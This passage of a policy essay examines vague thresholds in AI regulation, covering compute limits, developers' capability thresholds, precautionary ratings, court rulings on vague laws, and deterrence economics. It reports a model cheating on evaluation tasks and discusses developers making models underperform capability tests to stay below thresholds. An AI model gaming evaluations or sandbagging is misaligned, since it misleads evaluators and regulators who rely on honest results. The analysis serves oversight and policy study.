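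Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to gradually weaken the link between a model's capability and the compute used in its main training run. A year later, a paper Heim wrote with Erben reported that the link had already weakened. They attribute this to extra computing at the time of answering, synthetic data, and training in which a model learns from large numbers of its own attempts. They still thought compute was the best proxy available. Since one of the proxy's main defenders now grants much of the criticism, Hooker's doubts about the link's stability look better founded than they did in 2024.

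Inference compute is the most difficult case, because a developer can add it without further training. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative rather than experimental, so they do not show how often this happens. The paper still concludes that training thresholds are useful for a first screening, as long as other rules cover what happens after training. Heim and Koessler originally proposed something similar.

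CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, objects more broadly to relying on any single quantity. It criticises the compute thresholds as "unidimensional" and sees them as a departure from the technologically neutral approach with which the Act began. A rule that used both compute and the number of users would catch more of the models that matter, as Heim and Koessler also suggest. But each measure would need its own threshold, so the rule would still draw arbitrary lines.

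### Crowding just below the line

Bumpy rules also give people a reason to stay just below the threshold. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found an unusually large number with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

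The economists used this pattern to estimate what the rules cost. They estimated that the burden on firms above the threshold was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their main estimate, the total loss was about 3.4 percent of GDP, partly because some productive firms stayed smaller than they would otherwise have been. A threshold of 48 or 53 instead of 50 would have made little difference, because the losses came from attaching many duties to one number.

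A similar pattern among AI models would be a cluster of training runs at around 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a gap just above 10^25. Epoch's list cannot show whether this pattern exists. Five of its models have estimates of 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25, so there is no obvious gap, but all five predate the EU's duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Many of the estimates are also too rough to reveal the pattern. If a benchmark-based estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, a developer that stopped 5 percent short of the threshold would look the same as one that passed it comfortably. A proper test would need the compute totals that developers record for regulators, which are mostly confidential.

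Developers have some reason to keep models just below the threshold. Kumar and Manning note that the rules could make releasing models above it less attractive, in which case their forecasts would be too high. The incentive is probably strongest for smaller companies, because a company that wants to compete with models trained on 46 times the threshold compute cannot stay below the threshold for long by training less.

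Crowding might also do less harm in AI than in France. A firm that stops at 49 employees gives up useful work, and the public gains nothing in return. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that cuts its training compute will usually end up with a less capable and therefore less risky model, which is partly what the regulator wanted. But this assumes the developer simply trains less. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to keep a model's abilities while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an already trained model, and using more compute at inference. A developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 and then uses any of these may have avoided the duties without reducing the risk.

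## What should a developer do when a model may have crossed a capability threshold?

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be dangerous. A capability threshold can cover such a model because it refers to the dangerous ability itself rather than a proxy such as training compute. But developers nearly always define these thresholds in vague terms, and they often have to decide whether a model has reached one before they have enough test results.

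### The words that trigger safeguards

Most capability thresholds are in developers' own safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four, each paired with safeguards the company plans to apply. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open unprecedented ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

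Each company also defines particular dangers more specifically. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of Critical cyber capability, which mentions zero-day exploits (attacks on software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about). The Google DeepMind entry below comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

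| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Vague terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them | "significantly", "basic" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons of these kinds | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing them requires | "functionally substitute", "scarce" |
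| Anthropic, automated research | replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or cause "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | "dramatic" |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability (one of two routes) | find and exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention | "many", "hardened" |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | "low to medium", "severe" |

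Anthropic explains some of these terms. It describes the harm from novel weapons as comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and gives "hundreds" as an example of how few specialists have the scarce expertise. It defines "competitive cost" as within a factor of five, and gives a numerical definition of "dramatic acceleration". It does not explain "significantly help", although many disputes about biological weapons are likely to depend on what that phrase means.

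### Safeguards before certainty

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to keep the weaker safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

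Under this rule, the developer only needs to know whether a model is clearly short of the threshold, not whether it has crossed it. In effect, the rule adds a second, lower threshold, which is also vague because it depends on what counts as "sufficiently far away" from the first. Anthropic previously used a sixfold buffer between its models and the threshold. It dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about how large a buffer should be.

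OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web for its users, as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system met that threshold. In February 2026, also as a precaution, it treated a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind builds precaution into its testing with alert thresholds, which its models should reach before they reach the dangerous level.

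The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses, including in training, for risky actions. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The company had called its first results preliminary and was still testing, so it seems to have lacked evidence at first and then obtained it.

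Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that the company's thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it adds that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A precautionary rating can therefore protect the public from one company's model without persuading anyone else that similar models are dangerous.

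### Four people against five

Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence about biological risk, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. They gave 153 novices tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. About half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the whole workflow, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

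This does not show that AI was useless to the novices, because so few succeeded that one more or one fewer success would change the comparison a lot. When the researchers pooled the results from the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

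The developer is unsure here because evidence is missing. Those models had some effect on novices of this kind, and a larger trial would measure it more precisely. The main difficulty is time, since, as Anthropic points out, more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer may therefore have to release a model without knowing how much it helps novices, even though a trial could have measured this.

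Even if a developer knew that the uplift was exactly 1.4-fold, it would still have to decide whether the model would "significantly help" a novice. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on their main measure, but "significant" has a different meaning there: chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. In a big enough trial, even a 1.01-fold uplift could be statistically significant, though hardly anyone would think so little help mattered.

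Part of the remaining doubt is about whether the 1.4 should apply to each step or to the whole attempt. If making a weapon took five independent steps, and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attempt would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed (1.4^5). A framework could easily specify that the 1.4 applies to the whole attempt.

Even if a perfect trial measured exactly how much a model helps an attacker, the developer could not tell from the number alone whether the help is significant. Suppose AI makes an attempt at a catastrophic attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed. A factor of 1.01 is clearly not significant help and a factor of 10 clearly is, but no increase of 0.01 in between seems to make the difference. Considering the threshold's purpose helps a little, since a 40 percent rise in the chance of a catastrophic attack seems well worth preventing, but so does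 a rise of 30 or 20 percent.

### One model, three time horizons

An unsettled criterion can also change a measurement greatly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it reported three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it handled them another way.

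Imagine a framework that required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the trigger on the lowest figure and far above it on the other two. Running the same tasks a thousand more times would make all three figures more precise. But unless the figures moved a long way, they would still fall on opposite sides of 40, because no number of extra runs can determine whether a cheated task counts as completed. (The real case involves missing evidence as well, since METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.)

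The developer could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, so that nobody has to classify cheated runs. That would show what the model can do when it cannot cheat, but the trigger may have been meant to measure something else. If it was meant to identify when a model could do a week of honest research, cheated runs should probably count as failures. If it was meant to identify models that could evade human controls, finding a way round the scoring is itself evidence of that ability.

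Even after that is settled, it can be unclear whether a model has cheated. Copying the answer key is cheating and using a well-known software library is not, but writing a program to suit the particular examples the model expects the scorer to use is a borderline case.

### What to do about each kind of doubt

When evidence is missing, a developer should do the same thing under either account of vagueness. A model's effect on novices doesn't depend on the meaning of a word, so the developer should run more tests if the results could arrive in time to change its decision. Meanwhile, it should compare the harm from unnecessary safeguards with the harm from missing ones. A filter that wrongly blocks some biologists' questions is a nuisance, but a missing filter could contribute to mass deaths, so it makes sense to apply the safeguards even if the model has probably not crossed the threshold.

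When the criterion is unsettled, both accounts imply that the developer should stop repeating the same tests. An epistemicist can still act on her credence that a 1.4-fold uplift is significant help, and with stakes this high, even a fairly low credence favours safeguards. On the indeterminacy account, the developer has to choose a criterion, which it can do by asking what the threshold is for and whether preventing a 40 percent rise in the danger justifies the burden of the safeguards. The two approaches will usually lead to the same decision.

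Unlike an official with a borderline illness, developers wrote their own thresholds and can rewrite them. A developer could specify that cheated runs count as successes, or that any uplift above 1.2-fold is significant. An epistemicist might object that this moves the line set by the original wording, while on the indeterminacy account it may only fill a gap. Nobody could show that the line had moved, so the timing of the change matters more. A criterion chosen before the test results is much easier to trust than one chosen after the developer knows which answer would suit it.

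The accounts differ more over the phrase "cannot rule out". For an epistemicist, the phrase is literally true of every borderline case, because the model may have crossed a boundary that nobody can locate. On the indeterminacy account, the phrase is misleading when only the criterion is unsettled, because it suggests that further discovery might show that the model has not crossed the threshold.

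The practice still makes sense if "cannot rule out" means that the model is not clearly below the threshold. On both accounts, a borderline model is not clearly below it, and Anthropic's "sufficiently far away" test set a similar standard. The developer then treats unclear cases more strictly, which is roughly a rule of leniency in reverse.

Developers should nonetheless say which kind of doubt they have. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, outsiders could reasonably wait for more results, but waiting is pointless if a developer's doubt is only about the word "significant". In that case, the developer would tell outsiders more by saying that the model is neither clearly above nor clearly below the threshold, that more testing will not change this, and that it will treat the model as above it.

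### Defining capability by a score

A regulator could avoid some of these doubts by defining a capability threshold as a test score. The EU's threshold of "high-impact capabilities" covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The compute presumption is a stand-in for this threshold. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how to express the threshold as a number. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but is not Commission policy.

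Their method starts with a table of models and their results on several standard tests. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between the models. The proposal treats this combination as a measure of general capability. An example with more than 30 models and four tests gives these weights:

| Test | What it covers | Weight |
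|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To get a model's score, the regulator multiplies each result (a fraction between 0 and 1) by its weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. With GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as the reference, the threshold would be 0.99.

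Suppose a new model gets 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, 44 percent on GPQA-diamond, 50 percent on MATH-level-5 and 90 percent on HumanEval. Its score is

1.82 + 1.44 + 1.15 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 0.94

so it does not have high-impact capabilities. With 47 percent on GPQA-diamond, which means about six more correct answers out of 198, it would score 1.04 and be above the threshold. Clearly weak models would not need all the tests. In the proposal's illustration, a model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no others.

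The score settles which tests matter and how close to the leaders a model must be to "match" them, both of which the Act leaves open. It doesn't settle which models are the most advanced. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, and say that the threshold should separate the least capable of the most advanced models from the most capable of the rest. To set it, the regulator must first decide which models belong in each group, but it would do this once, in public and for every developer, which is clearly better than leaving each developer to guess.

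The proposal also recommends updating the tests and the threshold every six months, which should keep the figure from falling behind the technology, as the compute threshold has. The tests go out of date quickly. The proposal itself warned that leading models might already score too close to full marks on HumanEval for the test to distinguish them. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, another test on the proposed list, no longer measured programming ability well.

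A developer might deliberately make its model do badly on the tests. One of the proposal's replies is that a low score would damage the developer's reputation. This is a weak deterrent for a model close to the threshold, because customers would hardly notice if it gave six wrong answers to stay below it. A better safeguard is to let the regulator repeat the tests and use its own result if the model does substantially better.

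A general capability score also cannot show whether a model is dangerous. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), points out that a model with unremarkable general scores might still help people carry out cyberattacks, and proposes a second trigger based on tests for specific harms. But those tests are less mature, and regulators would have to decide how bad a result must be to trigger the extra duties.

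### Developers as judges of their own thresholds

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves what their thresholds mean. At Anthropic, a designated officer decides how to interpret the company's policy and, with the chief executive, whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework omits the details of its capability tests.

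A company has a financial interest in concluding that its model is below the threshold, and vagueness makes this conflict of interest harder to control. An auditor or whistleblower may be able to prove that a company falsified a test result, but if the company decides that a 1.4-fold uplift is not "significant", nobody can prove it wrong, whichever account of vagueness is true.

A company can also change how it words a threshold. Anthropic's definition of "dramatic acceleration" requires AI to progress at twice its baseline rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, if baseline progress is ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or about 81-fold. The February 2026 wording could also be read to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company clarified that it did not mean this. In July it added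 that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Both changes settled real doubts, and Anthropic published its reasons. But the July change, which took effect on the 8th, excluded a situation that might otherwise have counted. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR later reviewed the company's unredacted figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the 15th. By METR's calculation, the figures implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. If the baseline is ninefold progress a year, that speed would give 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at twice the baseline speed. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. None of this shows bad faith, but outsiders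 might struggle to distinguish it from a company adjusting its threshold for convenience.

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly treated models as above a threshold without proof. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models", a day after saying that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The policy allows this because it applies if the company does "observe or expect" a doubling.

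This record is some evidence that developers don't always choose the convenient reading, which would have let them wait. But the precautions may have been relatively easy to adopt. Anthropic says that the ASL-3 safeguards were manageable but that those for more capable models may not be. Companies can also weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

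A second defence is that judgement is unavoidable because fixed tests go out of date. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, saying that they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page in February that ruling out its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on its latest model's sabotage risk without waiting for the model to cross the threshold. This defence is a good argument for using judgement, but it doesn't show that the company should be the judge.

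Outside review is a better answer. METR had access to internal data and staff, and it publicly concluded that the published version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the redacted details could help competitors accelerate too. Readers of the November filing have even less information. Zinner found that it does not specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

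The policy requires outside review only when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold, so the company helps decide whether outsiders must check its work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. In its November determination, Anthropic says that it has met the threshold, but it based this on future models, so it is unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable.

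Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. An outside body would have less to gain than the developer from deciding that a 1.4-fold uplift is not "significant", though it would be no better at discovering whether it is.

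## Is it fair to penalise someone under a vague threshold?

A regulator can fine a company for being on the wrong side of a vague threshold even if the company could not tell which side it was on. This seems to conflict with the rule of law, the ideal that known rules, rather than officials' preferences, should settle how the state treats people. Endicott, in passages that Silk quotes, bases this ideal on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's principle that the law must be capable of guiding people's behaviour. A provider whose user was ill for ten days cannot tell from the words "serious harm" whether it must report the illness. If an official then fines the provider for not reporting, her own choice, rather than the law, seems to have decided the case.

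Epistemicists could reply that the law does settle the ten-day case. In *Vagueness in Law*, Endicott accepts that it may not, but denies that the rule of law requires the law to answer every case. He thinks the rule of law also includes a separate duty on judges to resolve disputes that the law leaves unresolved. A country where nobody could get a final decision on a borderline case would hardly be closer to the rule of law than one where a judge decides. A judge would act arbitrarily in the objectionable sense if she ignored the reasons behind the law, for example by ruling for a provider because she owned its shares.

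This is a good defence of letting the judge decide, since somebody has to, but it is a weaker defence of imposing a fine. If two neighbours dispute a strip of land, the judge has to rule against one of them. But a judge can refuse a regulator's request for a fine in a borderline case without depriving anyone of something they were entitled to.

Silk argues that the worry about the rule of law is the same whichever account of vagueness is true. Under any of them, the public sees a decision that could have gone the other way, and may stop trusting the courts or planning around what officials say. People would not be reassured to hear that a right answer exists but nobody can know it.

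The accounts describe the unfairness differently. If there is a hidden boundary, a provider may have broken a duty it could not discover. If there is none, the judge creates the duty and applies it to the provider's past conduct. Both are unfair for largely the same reason, although the second sounds worse because retroactive punishment is a standard example of injustice. We object to retroactive punishment largely because its victims had no chance to avoid it by obeying the law, and the same is true of punishment for breaking an undiscoverable duty. Silk's conclusion therefore seems right about penalties as well as public trust.

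The best argument for the fine is that the provider could see that the case was unclear. It could have reported the illness anyway and been safe on either account. This argument works when the safe course is easy, as filing a report usually is. It works less well for the developer whose compute total depends on nine abandoned batches of synthetic text, because notifying the Commission would bring expensive duties. That developer could at least ask the AI Office first. A company that stays well clear of a vague ban may have to give up a lawful product.

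### When American courts strike a law down

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have long read this as a limit on vague criminal laws. A law is "void for vagueness" if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it gives so little guidance that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the leading recent example. Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon. The crime usually carried at most ten years in prison, but it carried at least 15 for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". That term covered burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime that involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Prosecutors said that one of Johnson's earlier crimes,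 possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, was in the last group.

Under earlier rulings, judges could not consider what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. They had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and assess how risky that was. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found two uncertainties in this task. Judges did not know how to identify the ordinary case. An ordinary attempted burglary might end in a violent struggle, or the householder might shout from a window and the burglar run away. Judges also did not know how much risk was enough, because the four listed crimes were unclear guides. Scalia thought that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but that together they left judges guessing. The Court had decided four earlier cases on the same words since 2007 without finding a test that would settle the next one.

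Only the second uncertainty is vagueness in the philosophers' sense. The first resembles the dispute over whether METR should count cheated runs as successes, because judges disagreed about what to measure. Scalia remarked that even clear laws produce close cases, and he was more troubled that lower courts disagreed about which facts to consider. So, despite the vagueness doctrine's name, borderline cases alone do not make a law void.

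A law can be void for vagueness even if it clearly covers some cases. The Court had previously struck down a ban on grocers charging an "unjust or unreasonable" rate, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly be unreasonable. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that a law should be void only if it is vague in all its applications.

The government warned that dozens of criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" and would now be in doubt. Scalia disagreed, mainly because almost all of those laws apply the phrase to what a defendant actually did on a particular occasion. If prosecutors charge a driver with creating a substantial risk by speeding past a school, the jury can learn how fast he went and how many children were there, and then has to judge only whether that risk was substantial. Scalia added that few of those laws attach the phrase to a confusing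 list of examples. He also quoted Holmes, who wrote in a 1913 antitrust case that a person's fate often depends on "estimating rightly" a matter of degree.

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Johnson* to a similar phrase in a deportation law, even though deportation is not a criminal punishment. The Court has been more tolerant of vagueness in business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it reasoned that companies can be expected to check the law before they act and can sometimes ask the regulator to clarify it.

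A duty to report "serious harm" would probably survive the void-for-vagueness doctrine, since it concerns harm that has already happened. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is more open to challenge. A developer has to estimate the chance of attacks that have not happened and then decide whether that chance is "material", which resembles the pair of uncertainties in *Johnson*. But the estimate concerns an actual model that the developer can test, and the penalties are civil, so a court would probably uphold that definition too, though the case would be closer.

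### Foreseeable penalties in Europe

European human rights law has a similar requirement. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment without law, and the European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that people must be able to foresee what will make them liable.

In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the manager of a French supermarket had sold products such as vitamin C, which French courts classed as medicines that only pharmacists could sell. He complained that the definition of a "medicinal product" was too imprecise for him to know this. The Court accepted that such definitions often have grey areas, but held that these do not breach Article 7 if the law is clear enough in the large majority of cases. It also expected people who run a business to take special care in judging legal risks, with a lawyer's help if necessary. France's highest court of appeal had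 already taken a clear position on such products, so the manager should have realised that he risked prosecution.

*Cantoni* and *Johnson* are compatible, and neither court required a law to be free of borderline cases. In *Johnson*, Scalia asked whether judges had a workable way to apply the law, whereas in *Cantoni* the European Court asked how common the unclear cases were and whether a well-advised professional would have seen the risk of prosecution.

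The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same principle, and EU courts have applied it to large competition fines. It now matters to AI developers because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the AI Act allows these fines only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

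Suppose the Commission wanted to fine the developer in the earlier compute example for failing to notify it. If the developer had left its discarded samples out of the total, it would have little excuse, because the Commission's guidelines, though not binding, give clear warning that they count. If the total passed the threshold only because of the nine abandoned batches, the developer would have a much better defence. It could argue that it was not negligent to treat them as failed experiments, particularly if it had recorded its reasons at the time.

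Such a developer could also distinguish its case from *Cantoni*. The supermarket manager could have consulted earlier judgments on similar products, but no comparable judgments exist on what counts as training compute. The first companies fined under a new threshold will generally have a stronger complaint than later ones.

### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI has argued that AI laws in two American states are too vague. In December 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He thought xAI had not shown that its vagueness claim was likely to succeed, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

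Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is not perfectly clear on its own. But the law lists twelve topics the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets and whether they contain personal information. xAI objected that the list is not exhaustive, so a developer cannot know what else to include. Bernal replied that the federal appeals court for the region had accepted laws with no list of factors.

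xAI also complained that the law does not define "dataset". Bernal pointed out that the company used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. This is a good answer to the claim that xAI does not know what the word means, but it doesn't show that the word is precise. People use "bald" without difficulty too. It was enough here because the doctrine requires fair notice, not precision.

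Another of xAI's arguments was about ambiguity more than vagueness. The law refers to data used in "training" in one place and in "development" in another, and the company said it could not tell which data to disclose. Bernal said settling this would require evidence about what lawmakers intended and how the industry uses the terms. He left open the possibility that later evidence would change his view of the whole claim.

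The case is now before a federal appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* suggests that other transparency laws would be less threatened if xAI won on vagueness than if it won on free speech. That seems right, since a vagueness ruling would depend on this law's wording.

The second challenge was to a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In its April 2026 complaint, xAI called the law "unconstitutionally vague" and said that it "invites arbitrary enforcement" (The Colorado Sun, 2026). xAI also said that the law leaves the state's attorney general to define terms including "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" through later rules, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

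As summarised, the complaint seems inconsistent, because it also challenges the law's definition of "algorithmic discrimination" for exempting efforts to increase diversity. A definition can still be too vague. But leaving details to later rules is unfair to companies mainly if officials start imposing penalties before publishing those rules.

No court appears to have decided the question. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the state's AI law while the state worked on rules and a possible replacement (Konnath, 2026, *Colo. AG Agrees To Pause Enforcement Of Landmark AI Law*). A magistrate judge put enforcement on hold on 27 April (Privacy World, 2026, *Colorado AI Act*), and by July the state had repealed the law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

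A third xAI lawsuit challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images as overbroad, meaning that it restricts too much lawful speech, rather than as vague. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that in September 2026 a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had sued late and faced no irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the company's argument was correct, and xAI has appealed.

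### How much care an uncertain standard produces

The possibility of a fine affects even companies that are never fined, because they have to decide how careful to be. The classic analysis is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Calfee and Craswell's working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) sets out the mathematics for a profit-maximising firm that does not know exactly where a court will set the standard.

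Uncertainty gives such a firm a reason to take less care, because it might escape punishment even if it is careless. But it also gives the firm a reason to take more care than lawmakers intended, because each extra precaution makes punishment less likely.

Suppose a developer has to take "reasonable" precautions against misuse of its model, and must pay a €10 million penalty if a court finds them inadequate. If it spends €1 million on precautions, it has a 60 percent chance of being penalised. Spending €2 million lowers that to 30 percent, and €3 million to 5 percent. The table is in millions of euros and also includes invented figures for the expected harm to other people.

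| Cost of precautions | Expected penalty | Total cost to the firm | Expected harm to others | Precautions plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 |

The firm will spend €3 million because that minimises its total cost. If lawmakers want to minimise the combined cost of precautions and harm, they would prefer it to spend €2 million. The third million prevents only €0.5 million of harm but reduces the firm's expected penalty by €2.5 million. If the firm had known that €2 million was enough, it would have stopped there.

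An AI developer might spend the extra million on filters that block legitimate questions from biologists, or on reporting so many trivial incidents that officials miss the important ones. But if lawmakers have underestimated the harm, the extra care may be worthwhile.

If the penalty is €*F* million, the second million is worth spending only if 0.3*F* is more than 1, and the third only if 0.25*F* is more than 1. So the firm spends the right amount, €2 million, only if the penalty is between about €3.3 million and €4 million. It spends €1 million if the penalty is lower and €3 million if it is higher.

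Economists traditionally recommended setting the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of punishment. At the level of care lawmakers want, that gives €1.5 million divided by 0.3, or €5 million, which still makes the firm spend too much on care. Calfee and Craswell show that the best fixed fine depends on how quickly the chance of punishment falls as the firm takes more care, rather than on how high that chance is.

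Weak enforcement has the same effect as a small penalty. If regulators discovered only 30 percent of violations, a €10 million penalty would deter a firm no more than a €3 million penalty that was certain to be enforced, and the firm would spend only €1 million. This may be a realistic problem for rules about what developers do internally, where outsiders see little.

A firm may also take too little care if the standard is so uncertain that precautions barely reduce its chance of being penalised. Suppose that spending €1 million, €2 million or €3 million on precautions left a 50, 45 or 42 percent chance of the €10 million penalty. The firm's expected total costs would be €6 million, €6.5 million and €7.2 million, so it would again spend only €1 million. A moderately vague threshold can therefore make companies overcautious, while an extremely vague one can make them give up trying to comply.

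It also matters how penalties increase with the seriousness of a violation. Kolber would prefer them to rise gradually. Calfee and Craswell examine a rule that does this by making violators pay only for the harm beyond what the law allows. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so firms have no reason to take more care than the law requires. But they still have some chance of escaping payment altogether, so in their model uncertainty under this rule leads only to too little care, unless the court increases the payments to make up for the violators who escape.

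Later work disputes how useful this approach is. *Probabilistic Compliance* proposes instead that firms tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty falls, while the market for legal advice gradually makes them less compliant. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that uncertainty hurts a firm mainly by increasing the risk that regulators will disapprove of what it does, however it adjusts its precautions. They think this explains why large companies lobby for clear rules even when those rules are less favourable to them.

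### Fining only clear violations

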